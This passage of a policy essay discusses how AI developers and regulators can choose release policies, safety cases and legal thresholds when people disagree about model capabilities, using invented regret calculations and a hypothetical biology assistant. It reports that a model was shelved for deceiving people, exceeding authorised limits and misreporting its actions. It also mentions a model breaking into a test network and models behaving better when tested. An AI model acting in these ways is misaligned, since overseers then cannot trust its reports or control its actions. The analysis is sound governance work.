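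Mengesha also cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money to a common fund to avoid a catastrophe. When players did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Each expected the others to hold back. Uncertainty about where danger begins can therefore weaken safety efforts across an industry, even if every company would prefer to be careful.

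Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that deep uncertainty calls for early action and adaptive rules. They compare AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders helps most before complete information is available. They also find that major AI rules, including the EU's AI Act, can change but do not specify what information should prompt a change. In adaptive-pathways terms, these rules have later steps but no signposts. Kolt and colleagues don't always consider this a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate everything.

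Neither paper tests policies against a set of simulated futures, so neither can show that a robust policy for AI would work better than companies' existing policies. A small invented example at least shows what such an analysis would involve.

### Five policies for one uncertain model

Suppose a developer can't tell whether its model is harmless or dangerous. It could release the model without safeguards, release it with safeguards, hold it back, or test it and add safeguards only if the result meets a trigger. An ordinary trigger catches 80% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 30% of harmless ones. A rule-out trigger, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, catches 95% but raises a false alarm for 60%.

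Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 100, and safeguards reduce that loss to 20. Safeguards on a harmless model cause a loss of 10. When the model is dangerous, the average loss with the ordinary trigger is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 36. The other figures for triggers are calculated the same way.

| Policy | Loss if harmless | Loss if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
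| No safeguards | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Always safeguards | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Hold back | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Ordinary trigger | 3 | 36 | 16 |
| Rule-out trigger | 6 | 24 | 6 |

The lowest possible loss is 0 if the model is harmless and 20 if it is dangerous. A policy's regret in each case is its loss minus that minimum. The rule-out trigger has the smallest maximum regret. It isn't the best policy in either case, but its loss is never more than 6 above the minimum.

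Someone who is willing to put a probability on danger can compare expected losses instead.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Policy with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|
| Below 4.5% | No safeguards |
| 4.5% to 20% | Ordinary trigger |
| 20% to 50% | Rule-out trigger |
| Above 50% | Always safeguards |

Two people can therefore disagree a great deal about the danger and still want the same policy. Estimates of 21% and 49% lead to the same policy here, while estimates of 3% and 6% lead to different ones. The table shows which disagreements are worth gathering more evidence to resolve.

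Holding back never has the lowest expected loss, because safeguards do better in both states. This depends on the assumption that the safeguards work.

### Where each policy breaks

The next step is to change the assumptions and see which policies fail. Each view of capability suggests a different change. If the reasoning view is right, weak elicitation may cause tests to miss dangerous models more often than the developer thinks. If the pattern-matching view is right, a model's trained refusals may fail when a request is worded in an unfamiliar way. The table gives each policy's largest regret if the tests miss three times as many dangerous models, and if safeguards reduce the loss from a dangerous model only to 60.

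| Policy | Original assumptions | Tests miss three times as many | Safeguards do half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Always safeguards | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Hold back | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Ordinary trigger | 16 | 48 | 28 |
| Rule-out trigger | 6 | 12 | 22 |

Always using safeguards does slightly better than the rule-out trigger in both of the new columns. The ordinary trigger does much worse when the tests are poor, because it then catches only 40% of dangerous models. When the safeguards are weak, the best response to a dangerous model is to hold it back, and anyone who puts the chance of danger above about 61% should do so.

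Whether the rule-out trigger is better than always using safeguards depends mainly on its catch rate. If it catches less than 87.5% of dangerous models, its largest regret rises above 10 and always using safeguards is better. False alarms alone can't make the trigger the worse choice, because even if it flagged every harmless model, the developer would use safeguards no more often than if it always used them. A developer choosing between the two should therefore focus on measuring how many dangerous models its tests miss.

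Sprenger describes a related method called info-gap, in which the analyst starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before a policy stops being acceptable. If the developer will accept a regret of up to 10, the rule-out trigger stays acceptable as long as the estimate of its catch rate is off by no more than 7.5 percentage points. That margin is thin, given that nobody can measure the catch rate directly because developers have few models they know to be dangerous to try their tests on.

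Suppose the developer revises the plan by also running a filter on every model. The filter adds a loss of 2 if the model is harmless, and on its own it reduces the loss from a dangerous model from 100 to 60. Full safeguards still switch on when the rule-out trigger is met. The largest regret is now 6.8, which is 0.8 higher than before, but the catch rate can fall to 75% before the largest regret exceeds 10. This makes the margin of error nearly three times as wide.

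### Promises, policies and stress tests

The example so far assumes that the developer follows its policy. Suppose the ordinary trigger is part of an if-then commitment, which the developer keeps 70% of the time and otherwise releases the model without safeguards. The loss from a dangerous model rises to 0.7 × 36 + 0.3 × 100 = 55.2, and the largest regret rises from 16 to 35.2. A developer can break such a commitment because a rival pulls ahead or the required safeguard turns out to be unachievable, as happened at Anthropic.

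A capability-triggered policy has the same weakness. If a developer followed the rule-out trigger only 70% of the time, its largest regret would be 26.8, which is higher than if it always followed the ordinary trigger. It would have to follow the rule-out trigger at least 92% of the time to do as well as a developer that always uses safeguards. A strict rule can therefore do worse than a looser one if its strictness makes the developer more likely to abandon it.

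| | If-then commitment | Capability-triggered policy | Robust decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it provides | A public promise about a future response | A working rule for each model | A way to compare promises, rules and permanent safeguards |
| What people who disagree must accept | The trigger, the test and the response | The developer's judgement in applying the rule | A list of futures and the rough size of the losses |
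| Largest regret in the example | 16 if kept, 35.2 if kept 70% of the time | 6 with good tests, more than 10 if they catch under 87.5% | None of its own, since it is used to choose a policy |
| Main weakness | The developer may break it | The developer may interpret it generously | The analyst may leave out the future that matters |

Pairing promises with the ordinary trigger is a choice made for this example. A company could publicly promise to follow a rule-out trigger, and some companies have acted on doubt alone when deciding on biology safeguards.

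A developer can use the three approaches together. Robust decision-making helps the developer choose a trigger and shows which assumptions the choice depends on. A capability-triggered policy turns the choice into instructions for staff, including who runs the tests and when. An if-then commitment gives outsiders a promise they can hold the company to. If a developer had time for only one, a capability-triggered policy would probably protect the public most, because an analysis doesn't put any safeguard in place and a promise is hard to keep without a working policy. But the developer would then choose its trigger without knowing how badly that trigger could fail.

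Always using safeguards requires no trigger and does well throughout the example. When safeguards cause little disruption, this policy is the baseline that a trigger must outperform. Triggers are useful mainly when the response is very disruptive, such as a long pause. In the example, if safeguards on a harmless model caused a loss of 40 instead of 10, always using them would have a largest regret of 40, compared with 24 for the rule-out trigger and 16 for the ordinary one. The ordinary trigger would then be the best of the three because false alarms would be the bigger problem. This supports using a rule-out trigger for a filter and requiring stronger evidence before a halt.

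### Beliefs return through the choice of futures

Critics can object that the method only hides the argument about probability. The analyst must still decide which futures are worth protecting against, and in effect gives any future left out a probability of zero. In the example, "dangerous" gets the same attention as "harmless" whether people think its chance is 50% or one in a million.

Whoever decides which opinions count as reasonable can decide the result. Suppose we judge each policy by how much its expected loss exceeds the lowest available at each estimate of the danger. If everyone's estimate lies between 2% and 50%, the excess is at most 4.4 for the rule-out trigger and 4.5 for the ordinary trigger, so they are practically tied. If the highest estimate is 30%, the ordinary trigger's excess is at most 1.7, and it becomes the clear choice.

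Lempert and colleagues accept part of this. They write that their approach is most vulnerable when the set of futures is not diverse enough, and they advise analysts to include some futures that may be impossible, since people can remove those later. They also allow analysts to use probabilities again near the end, once the analysis has narrowed the dispute to a few important facts. By then the parties need to agree only on whether a probability is above or below some figure, such as 20%, which is easier than agreeing on the probability itself.

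This works well for known uncertainties but less well for surprises. A computer can search a list of assumptions much more thoroughly than a person can, but a person still has to write the list. For example, an analyst might reasonably have left out a future in which GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy, the AISI test network with no planted way in.

The loss figures also depend on people's beliefs. If the loss from an unprotected dangerous model were more than 220 instead of 100, always using safeguards would have a lower maximum regret than the rule-out trigger, even with a 95% catch rate. People who think about a lost week of research will choose a different number from people who think about a pandemic. *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* partly addresses this by keeping the objectives separate and showing people the trade-offs between them, so that nobody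 has to convert everything to one scale in advance. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, go further, using the lake to address disputes in which the parties don't even agree on what problem they are solving. For AI, each side could run the analysis with its own futures and losses, and the parties could then look for policies that rank near the top in both analyses.

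### Measures of robustness can disagree

In the lake study, three definitions of robustness led to similar strategies, but in the invented example the definition changes the choice. The rule-out trigger has the smallest maximum regret, while always using safeguards has the smallest maximum loss, 20 compared with 24. A developer that wants to limit its worst-case loss would always use safeguards, and one that wants to limit how much worse its choice could turn out than the best alternative would use the trigger, yet both could call their choice robust.

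A policy's regret also depends on which other policies are being considered. Adding a very expensive security programme, with a loss of 60 if the model is harmless and 12 if it is dangerous, lowers the best possible loss for a dangerous model from 20 to 12. Hardly anyone concerned about regret would choose the programme, because its largest regret is 60. But adding it raises the rule-out trigger's largest regret to 12 and leaves that of always using safeguards at 10, which reverses the order of the two best policies.

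Results from worst-case measures can also depend on how many futures an analyst samples. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, studied climate policy with a threshold for the collapse of an ocean current. Because very high damage was unlikely but had no clear upper limit, the worst case became worse as they sampled more futures. Two analysts with the same beliefs could reach different answers if one ran 100 futures and the other ran 10,000. They instead averaged over a fixed share of the worst outcomes, which is more stable but requires someone to choose the share.

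McInerney and colleagues tested two rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes. One maximises a weighted average of the expected result and the bad cases, and the other maximises the expected result as long as the bad cases stay above a minimum. Both produced the same trade-off and could lead to more early investment in cutting emissions than the standard analysis. Better information was also worth more under these rules, which would be a reason for a cautious AI developer to spend more on evaluations. McInerney and colleagues decline to say which rule is best, because they see that as a value judgement for the decision-maker.

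Savage knew that the rule of minimizing the largest regret could work badly for a group. The number of people who hold an opinion doesn't affect the result, so one person with an extreme view can determine it, and participants can gain by misreporting what they believe. Lempert and colleagues try to avoid this by replacing mechanical use of the rule with repeated discussion in which people see where each strategy fails. That requires participants who can question one another's assumptions. A developer that chose the futures, losses and measure of robustness by itself could make the analysis favor almost any of the five policies above, except perhaps releasing a model with no safeguards.

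## How can a safety case be written to hold whichever view is right?

A developer that has chosen a robust policy still has to justify each release to people who disagree about what the model can do. One way is to write the central argument of the safety case twice, once assuming that the pattern-matching view is right and once assuming that the reasoning view is. The developer releases the model only if the top claim follows in both versions.

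A hypothetical company wants to sell access to a general assistant that knows a lot of biology and can search the web and run code. The assistant runs on the company's own computers, and a separate model filters requests and answers. The safety case's top claim is that for six months after release, the assistant won't give people without specialist training enough help to make a dangerous pathogen. The company wants at least 95% confidence in that claim in each branch.

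### Two branches, one claim

| | Pattern-matching branch | Reasoning branch |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can probably do | Repeat published methods, but not rescue an experiment that fails in an unusual way | More than the tests found, including working out why an experiment failed |
| Likeliest route to harm | Someone asks for a known method in wording that the assistant's trained refusals don't cover | A patient user gives the assistant better tools and a large computing budget |
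| Most useful test | Requests for known methods in rare languages, in code or spread over several conversations | A skilled red team, with plenty of time and money, tries to get a complete plan |

The company shouldn't average the two branches. Suppose its confidence in the top claim is 99% in the pattern-matching branch but only 60% in the reasoning branch. A manager who is 90% sure of the pattern-matching view would calculate an overall confidence of 95.1% and approve the release. Someone who holds the reasoning view would see a 40% chance that the claim is false. Under the two-branch rule the case fails, so the company has to add a safeguard, shorten the period or narrow the claim, for instance by giving the biology features only to scientists whose identities it has checked.

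Under this rule, a view that turns out to be wrong can still delay a release. The rule is also inadequate when each branch of the safety case relies on the reassuring part of its own view.

| | Trained refusals hold on unfamiliar requests | Trained refusals fail on unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant can't guide a novice** | Safe | Safe, because the user gains little (the pattern-matching view) |
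| **Assistant can guide a novice** | Safe, because it refuses (the reasoning view) | Unsafe |

A carelessly written case would reach the conclusion "safe" in both branches, in one because the assistant is too weak to help and in the other because it is smart enough to refuse. But a model that reasons well about biology might have learned its refusals as surface patterns. Neither branch covers that model, which belongs in the bottom right cell.

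The company can close the gap by letting a branch rely on a reassuring belief only when separate evidence supports it. For the assistant, the simplest way to do this is to require both branches to hold even if the trained refusals do nothing, which means the safety case must rest on the filter and the limits on accounts.

### Two lines of support

Within a branch, a developer can support the same claim in more than one way, which engineers call a multi-legged argument. One sound leg is enough to support the claim, but both branches have to hold.

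Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied how much confidence a second leg, or line of argument, adds. Their example is a safety system that should fail fewer than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. One leg is testing, which relies on an oracle, a method for judging whether each output is correct. The other is a proof that the program matches its specification. The oracle or the specification could be wrong, and these errors are related, since people who misunderstood what the system should do would probably get both wrong.

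They treated confidence as an expert's subjective probability that the claim is true, and calculated how it changes when the tests find no failures and the proof succeeds. In one reasonably plausible case, the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third. They warned against simply calculating that two legs that each give 90% confidence together give 99%.

That calculation is correct only if the legs fail independently. If each is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Now suppose that both rely on an assumption that fails 5% of the time and ruins both when it does, and that each leg is still wrong 10% of the time overall. Let q be the chance that a leg is wrong when the shared assumption holds. Then

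0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10

so q is about 5.3%. The chance that both legs are wrong is

0.05 + 0.95q² ≈ 5.3%

The two figures match only by coincidence, because of the numbers chosen. Adding the second leg cuts the doubt roughly in half, but would cut it to a tenth if the two legs were independent. The next table repeats the calculation for other values, with each leg still wrong 10% of the time.

| How often the shared assumption fails | How often both legs are wrong |
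|---|---|
| Never | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10% |

In the reasoning branch for the biology assistant, the first leg is a capability test, in which the assistant fails to guide novices through a harmless stand-in for the dangerous work. The second is a safeguard test, in which a red team fails to get a dangerous plan past the filter. Although the tests look different, the same staff may have run both with the same prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods. If they don't know about a technique that makes the assistant much more useful, they will underestimate what it can do and probably miss the attacks that depend on that technique.

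If that happens 5% of the time, the remaining doubt is 5.3% and the branch just misses the 95% bar. A third leg with the same weakness would hardly help, because the doubt would still be at least 5%. The company would do better to hire an outside red team that develops its own methods. If this cut the rate of shared failure to 1%, and each leg were still wrong 10% of the time, the doubt would fall to 1.8% and the branch would pass.

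Nobody can measure how often elicitation fails in this way, so the 5% is a guess. The calculation is still useful for deciding where to spend money, because it shows that one doubtful assumption matters more than the number of tests built on it. Using different staff only partly solves the problem, since two teams that learned their techniques from the same published papers could miss the same thing.

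The two tests in the pattern-matching branch also share a weakness. If the company wrote both in English, in the style of a textbook, the capability test would miss knowledge the assistant has picked up from, say, Russian laboratory manuals, and the safeguard test would miss requests in Russian.

Littlewood and Wright also found that a second leg can succeed completely and still leave the expert less confident than before. In an invented example of how this happens, 1,000 models are safe to release and 1,000 aren't. The same testers run both tests on a model, and for a tenth of each group those testers are so weak that they never find anything wrong.

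- **Capability test.** Competent testers clear every safe model and 2% of the unsafe ones. Including the models that weak testers clear, 1,000 safe and 118 unsafe models pass, so a model that passes is safe 89.4% of the time.
- **Safeguard test.** Competent testers find at least a small hole in 30% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones. Of the models that passed the first test, 730 safe ones and about 102 unsafe ones now come through with no holes at all. A model with two clean results is safe 87.8% of the time.

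By itself, a clean safeguard test would have raised confidence from 50% to 79%. After the first result, it lowers confidence, because most of the unsafe models not yet ruled out had weak testers, and weak testers produce clean results. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. A developer can guard against it by planting a few known flaws and checking that the testers find them.

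### Looking for reasons the case might fail

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) builds on Assurance 2.0, a method in which the people writing a case set out the argument for the claim, the reasons the argument might fail (called defeaters), and the doubt that remains after they have dealt with the defeaters. One example of a defeater is the possibility that the results were clean because the testers were weak.

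People who disagree about a model's capabilities look for different faults in its safety case, so the company can pay someone from each side to attack the whole case before release.

Suppose a reviewer objects that a user could break a dangerous method into 20 harmless questions and ask them from five accounts. The company might link accounts that share a payment card and screen them together. A user with five cards could still get through, so this would reduce the risk without removing it. In established safety practice, someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk must then either do so under their own name or pay for more protection.

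Barrett and colleagues also ask authors to list their simplifications and explain why each is true enough for the decision. The division into two views is one such simplification. It is true enough for choosing tests, but it doesn't fit the model that reasons about biology and has shallow refusals.

Their larger worry is that a company can now produce a safety case that nobody there understands, because staff are in a hurry and AI can write a coherent document for them. They propose that the person who makes the decision should have to explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. That person should also list what they don't understand and whether it matters. The list could include whether the assistant really reasons, with a note that this doesn't matter as long as both branches of the case hold.

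The evidence for the proposal is limited so far. Barrett and colleagues tried it on two scenarios, one of which involves a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. They devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but do not yet know whether they work.

### What 95% confidence is worth

In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) start from "the inevitability of uncertainty". People can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true, and much of the doubt comes from lack of knowledge. Bishop and colleagues therefore expect expert judgement to keep a role in safety cases.

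A small doubt about the argument can outweigh everything in it. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in 100,000, and can say nothing about what happens if that is wrong. In the worst case, the other 1% means certain disaster. The most the expert can then claim is a yearly chance below

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1%

which is about a thousand times weaker than the original claim. Almost all of it comes from the doubt. To support an objective like one in ten million in this way, the expert would have to be more than 99.99999% confident, which no argument about a new AI model can justify.

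The solution is to argue separately about what would happen if the main argument were wrong. Very few people want to make a pathogen, and those who do still need materials and a laboratory. If the company could show that even an unfiltered assistant would lead to a catastrophe in at most one year in 1,000, the same expert could claim a yearly chance of catastrophe of about one in 50,000. At the company's own bar of 95%, the figure would be about one in 17,000. This backup argument is more about people and laboratories than about the model, so the two sides have less to disagree about, though they may still disagree about how much a strong model would help with the laboratory work.

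### When the case lapses

The company next writes down each assumption, what would show it to be false, and when it must be renewed or dropped. For example, the release might be on 1 February 2027 and the whole case might lapse on 31 July.

| Assumption | Branch | What would show it false | When the company must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone rarely gets a novice through the laboratory work | Pattern-matching | A trial in which a current model at least doubles the completion rate | When a new trial reports, or on 30 April if none has |
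| The red team tried the methods that attackers will use | Reasoning | A working jailbreak of a kind that the team never tried | Within two days of the report |
| The filter misses no more than 2% of dangerous requests | Both | Nine or more misses in a weekly sample of 200 | The same day |
| Users have the version that the company tested | Both | New training, a new tool or a higher token limit | Before the change goes live |
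| Nobody outside the company has the weights | Both | Signs that someone has copied them | At once |

The dates matter most for assumptions that nobody is measuring. The company can't rely indefinitely on a laboratory trial of mid-2025 models just because nobody has run another. If no new trial results are out by 30 April, the old trial no longer counts as support for the pattern-matching branch, which then has to rely on the filter.

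The third row is a live indicator, a measurement the company takes while the system is in use. Each week, staff send 200 new dangerous requests through the public version and count how many get past the filter. Nine or more set off an alarm. If the true miss rate is 2%, staff should see about four, and a false alarm would occur in only 2% of weeks, or about once a year. If the miss rate rose to 6%, the count would reach nine in 85% of weeks, so the alarm would probably go off within a week or two.

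Staff can only send the kinds of requests they have thought of, so the sample will show if the filter has got worse but won't reveal new kinds of attack. To find those, the company has to watch for jailbreaks that other people report or sell. The sample could also mislead if the filter came to recognise the staff's writing style, which is a reason to change the writers often.

An alarm is useful only if it leads to a response. OpenAI has proposed strict responses for its own training runs. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, training pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time. A finding that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, immediately starts a plan for pausing every affected run. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice internally when it published them in September 2026.

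Pausing is harder after release, when the damage may already be outside the company's control. In their robotics example, Barrett and colleagues examine the delay between detecting a problem and responding, increases in the model's ability while the safety case is in force, and code already shipped in finished products. The biology assistant raises a problem like the last one, because the company can cut off a user but can't take back instructions the user has saved. The safeguards therefore have to stop the first dangerous answer, and monitoring can only limit what follows.

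### Deciding on what the model does

A developer can also base a release criterion on behaviour, for example that the model must not lie about its work. Both sides can apply the criterion without agreeing on why the model behaves as it does.

OpenAI made a decision of this kind on 28 September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. It also went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model had problems staying within authorised limits and accurately reporting its own actions.

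On the pattern-matching view, the model had probably learned deceptive habits in training, and these could reappear on tasks that looked similar. On the reasoning view, it may have worked out that a false report would earn a better score. Either way, the model could give users a false account of what it had done, so OpenAI didn't need to know which explanation was right before it cancelled the launch.

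Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says the model was also expected to improve substantially on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks without human help. That made its faults more serious, because a person who leaves a model to work alone has fewer chances to notice that it has exceeded its instructions. The cancellation is therefore good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a commercially attractive release because of observed behaviour.

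It is weaker evidence about the standard OpenAI applied. Outsiders can't tell from "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar is, how far below it the model fell, or whether the company had set it before seeing the results. Using a withheld model inside the company also still carries risk. Jain acknowledged this, saying that development should be safe in both settings, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, includes alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment.

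Behavioural criteria work much better for rejecting a model than for approving one. A few clear lies are enough to reject it. If a model tells no lies in 1,000 test tasks, the usual 95% upper limit on its rate of lying is about 0.3%, so it could still lie in up to 3,000 of a million tasks a day. That limit also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Someone with the pattern-matching view will doubt this because users will bring unfamiliar tasks, and someone with the reasoning view will doubt it because the model may recognise a test and behave better.

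The company could require that the biology assistant never hide a step it has taken or try to get around the filter. A single confirmed violation would stop the release in both branches. A clean record would be at most one leg of the argument, and it would share a weakness with any other test the assistant could recognise, since the assistant might behave well only because it is being tested.

### Does writing a safety case make people less careful?

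The oldest objection to safety cases is that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, has prominently made this objection. The standard example is a British Nimrod, a military reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

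The two-branch method gives some protection, because the authors have to take seriously a view that many of them reject. But the same people write both branches, and both can still be one-sided. Under OpenAI's guidelines, 卜 reports, a different member of staff looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk separately and sets out both in a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the training run.

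Appointing a dissenter and giving people vetoes protects well against laziness but less well against commercial pressure. They all work for the same company, so a pressure that affects one of them probably affects the others, like the shared assumption in the earlier calculation. An outside dissenter whose pay doesn't depend on the answer would be more valuable than a second one from inside the company.

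Clymer and colleagues suggested going further, with a "risk case" that argues the system is dangerous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that safety authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. This objection counts more against the name than the idea, because rejecting a replacement for safety cases doesn't show that an opposing argument is useless alongside one. OpenAI's dissent report is close to such an argument.

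### How AI cases depart from engineering practice

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a March 2026 paper by specialists in safety engineering and law, argues more broadly that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without having adopted most of the practice. In AI safety cases, they mainly argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is one step among many. The paper also finds gaps in researchers' arguments. In the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, for instance, test evidence is placed directly under a claim about novel attacks, with no argument for why it supports the claim.

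The criticism applies to the biology assistant as described so far, since all the evidence comes from after training. A fuller case would begin with decisions about the training data, such as removing papers on dangerous pathogens before training starts. This should work well if the pattern-matching view is right, because a model can't repeat what it never saw. It should help less if the model can reason, since it might work out some of the missing steps or find them online. The safety case should therefore include the measure in both branches but give it more weight in the pattern-matching branch.

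Engineering practice also offers a way to decide when to stop adding safeguards. Under UK regulation, a company must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. People who disagree about the size of a risk can often agree that this rule requires a cheap measure, but they will disagree about expensive ones for the same reasons they disagree about pauses.

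AI developers can reply that their systems are harder to analyse than engines, and the paper accepts part of this. It expects that many quantitative methods from engineering will be hard to apply to AI, and its own example is an illustration that hasn't been applied to a real release. OpenAI likewise says in its September guidelines that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. This difficulty is a good reason to claim less confidence, but it doesn't justify leaving out decisions made during training, which the developer knows more about than anyone else.

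### Will companies write demanding ones?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to how safety cases affect researchers and doubts that companies will write good ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* summarises the first objection as a worry about bad "epistemic effects" and a preference for simply collecting evidence. The paper replies that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's complaint fits cases which merely confirm a decision already made. A fair test of which kind a company has written is whether anything on its list of assumptions could realistically stop the release.

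The second objection is harder to answer. Greenblatt thinks companies are unlikely to produce cases that show a very low risk from extremely capable AI if it arrives within a few years. They would need security against the most capable states, and strong evidence that a model isn't scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate. He doesn't expect companies to pause until they have both, because they would fall too far behind their rivals. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause fits this prediction. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence against it, because the company gave up only one launch, rather than waiting for years, and was selling a successor by November.

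A company could write the two-branch case for the biology assistant with existing methods, because the harm is specific, the weights stay on the company's own computers, and both branches can rely heavily on a filter. The case would be much harder to write for a model that could replace the company's own researchers. The model's monitors might share its weaknesses, and people who distrusted its test results would also distrust any safety analysis it had helped to write. If either branch failed for that model, the company could still publish that branch, including the assumption that made it fail. Greenblatt's preference for evidence about danger is a reason to do so, since outsiders would learn more from a failed branch than from a finished case that assumes the problem doesn't exist.

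## What can regulators require when they cannot settle the dispute?

A law can require companies to publish the failed branch of a safety case, even if they would never do so voluntarily. But lawmakers can't wait for researchers to agree on whether models reason, and their rules may last for years. For each kind of rule, they can at least ask whether it would still make sense if the other view of capability proved right.

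| Legal tool | What it assumes about capability | If the pattern-matching view is right | If the reasoning view is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models | Covers some harmless models and may miss a small specialised one | Misses ability that users add after training |
| Capability threshold | Someone can measure the dangerous ability | High scores cause false alarms | Low scores hide real dangers |
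| Required framework | The developer can judge its own models and explain how | Costs little beyond paperwork | Protects only as well as the framework the company writes |
| Incident reporting | Small failures will come before large ones | Shows where trained refusals fail | Useful, unless the first serious incident is a catastrophe |
| Outside review | Reviewers can get enough access and expertise | Can expose inflated scores | Can expose weak elicitation |
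| General resilience | Almost nothing about any particular model | Still protects against human attackers | Helps, but may not stop a new kind of attack |

The last two columns are inferences from the two views, since nobody has tried the tools side by side. Capability thresholds depend most on the disputed measurements and are awkward to write into a statute. Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research three times in sixteen months, and a legislature could hardly amend a statute that often.

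### Counting computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. These are single steps of arithmetic. Engineers often estimate the number for a language model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴, just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens it comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the Act's extra duties apply.

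Nobody thinks the second model is dangerous and the first one safe. The threshold is useful because a company knows the figure before training starts and can't easily argue about it afterwards, but it is only loosely linked to danger. Kolt and colleagues point out that a model's average error in predicting text falls fairly predictably as computing power grows, while particular abilities can appear without warning.

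A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as training compute grows. Kolt and colleagues report that training compute grew by four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024. If that growth continues at 4.5 times a year, a threshold that only the largest model meets today will, in three years, cover models trained with about a ninetieth of the compute of the largest model at that time (4.5³ ≈ 91). The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the systemic-risk part of its code of practice, wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and suggested raising it, taking capability into account, or giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

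The threshold can also miss danger. AISI's cyber tests showed that a higher token limit can let a model complete much longer tasks without further training. If the reasoning view is right, gains like this matter most, and a count of training operations doesn't measure them. On the pattern-matching view, the danger depends on which texts the model was trained on, so a small model trained heavily on virology papers might be a greater concern than a large general one.

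Both problems are tolerable if crossing the line only obliges a company to answer questions, but they would be much worse if it triggered a ban.

### The European code

The Safety and Security chapter turns the Act's general duties into a procedure. It is voluntary, but a company that follows it has a recognised way of complying with the law, and the European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed. A signatory works through four steps before it puts a model on the market:

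1. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. It analyses each one with tests of the model, evidence from elsewhere and an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again.

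For the third step, the company must define measurable tiers of risk in advance, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must always be beyond the current model's capabilities. The company must also estimate when it will reach that tier, and it may give a range or a probability distribution. This requirement is useful when people disagree because it puts a forecast and its assumptions on record, so a regulator can later compare them with what happened.

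**Acceptance criteria.** The code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that setting the criteria in advance prevents a company from relaxing them when a launch is near. This protection is limited, because a company may update its framework at any time if it records how and why. The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the code also departs from common practice by requiring companies to estimate the risk itself instead of just comparing test scores with a threshold.

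The company then has to leave a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may improve after the assessment, the tests may not have brought out its full ability, and people may get around the safeguards. The first two correspond to g and e in the earlier formula for a model's real ability, the terms that people with the reasoning view consider large. The code also mentions how accurate similar past assessments were, which could show errors in either direction.

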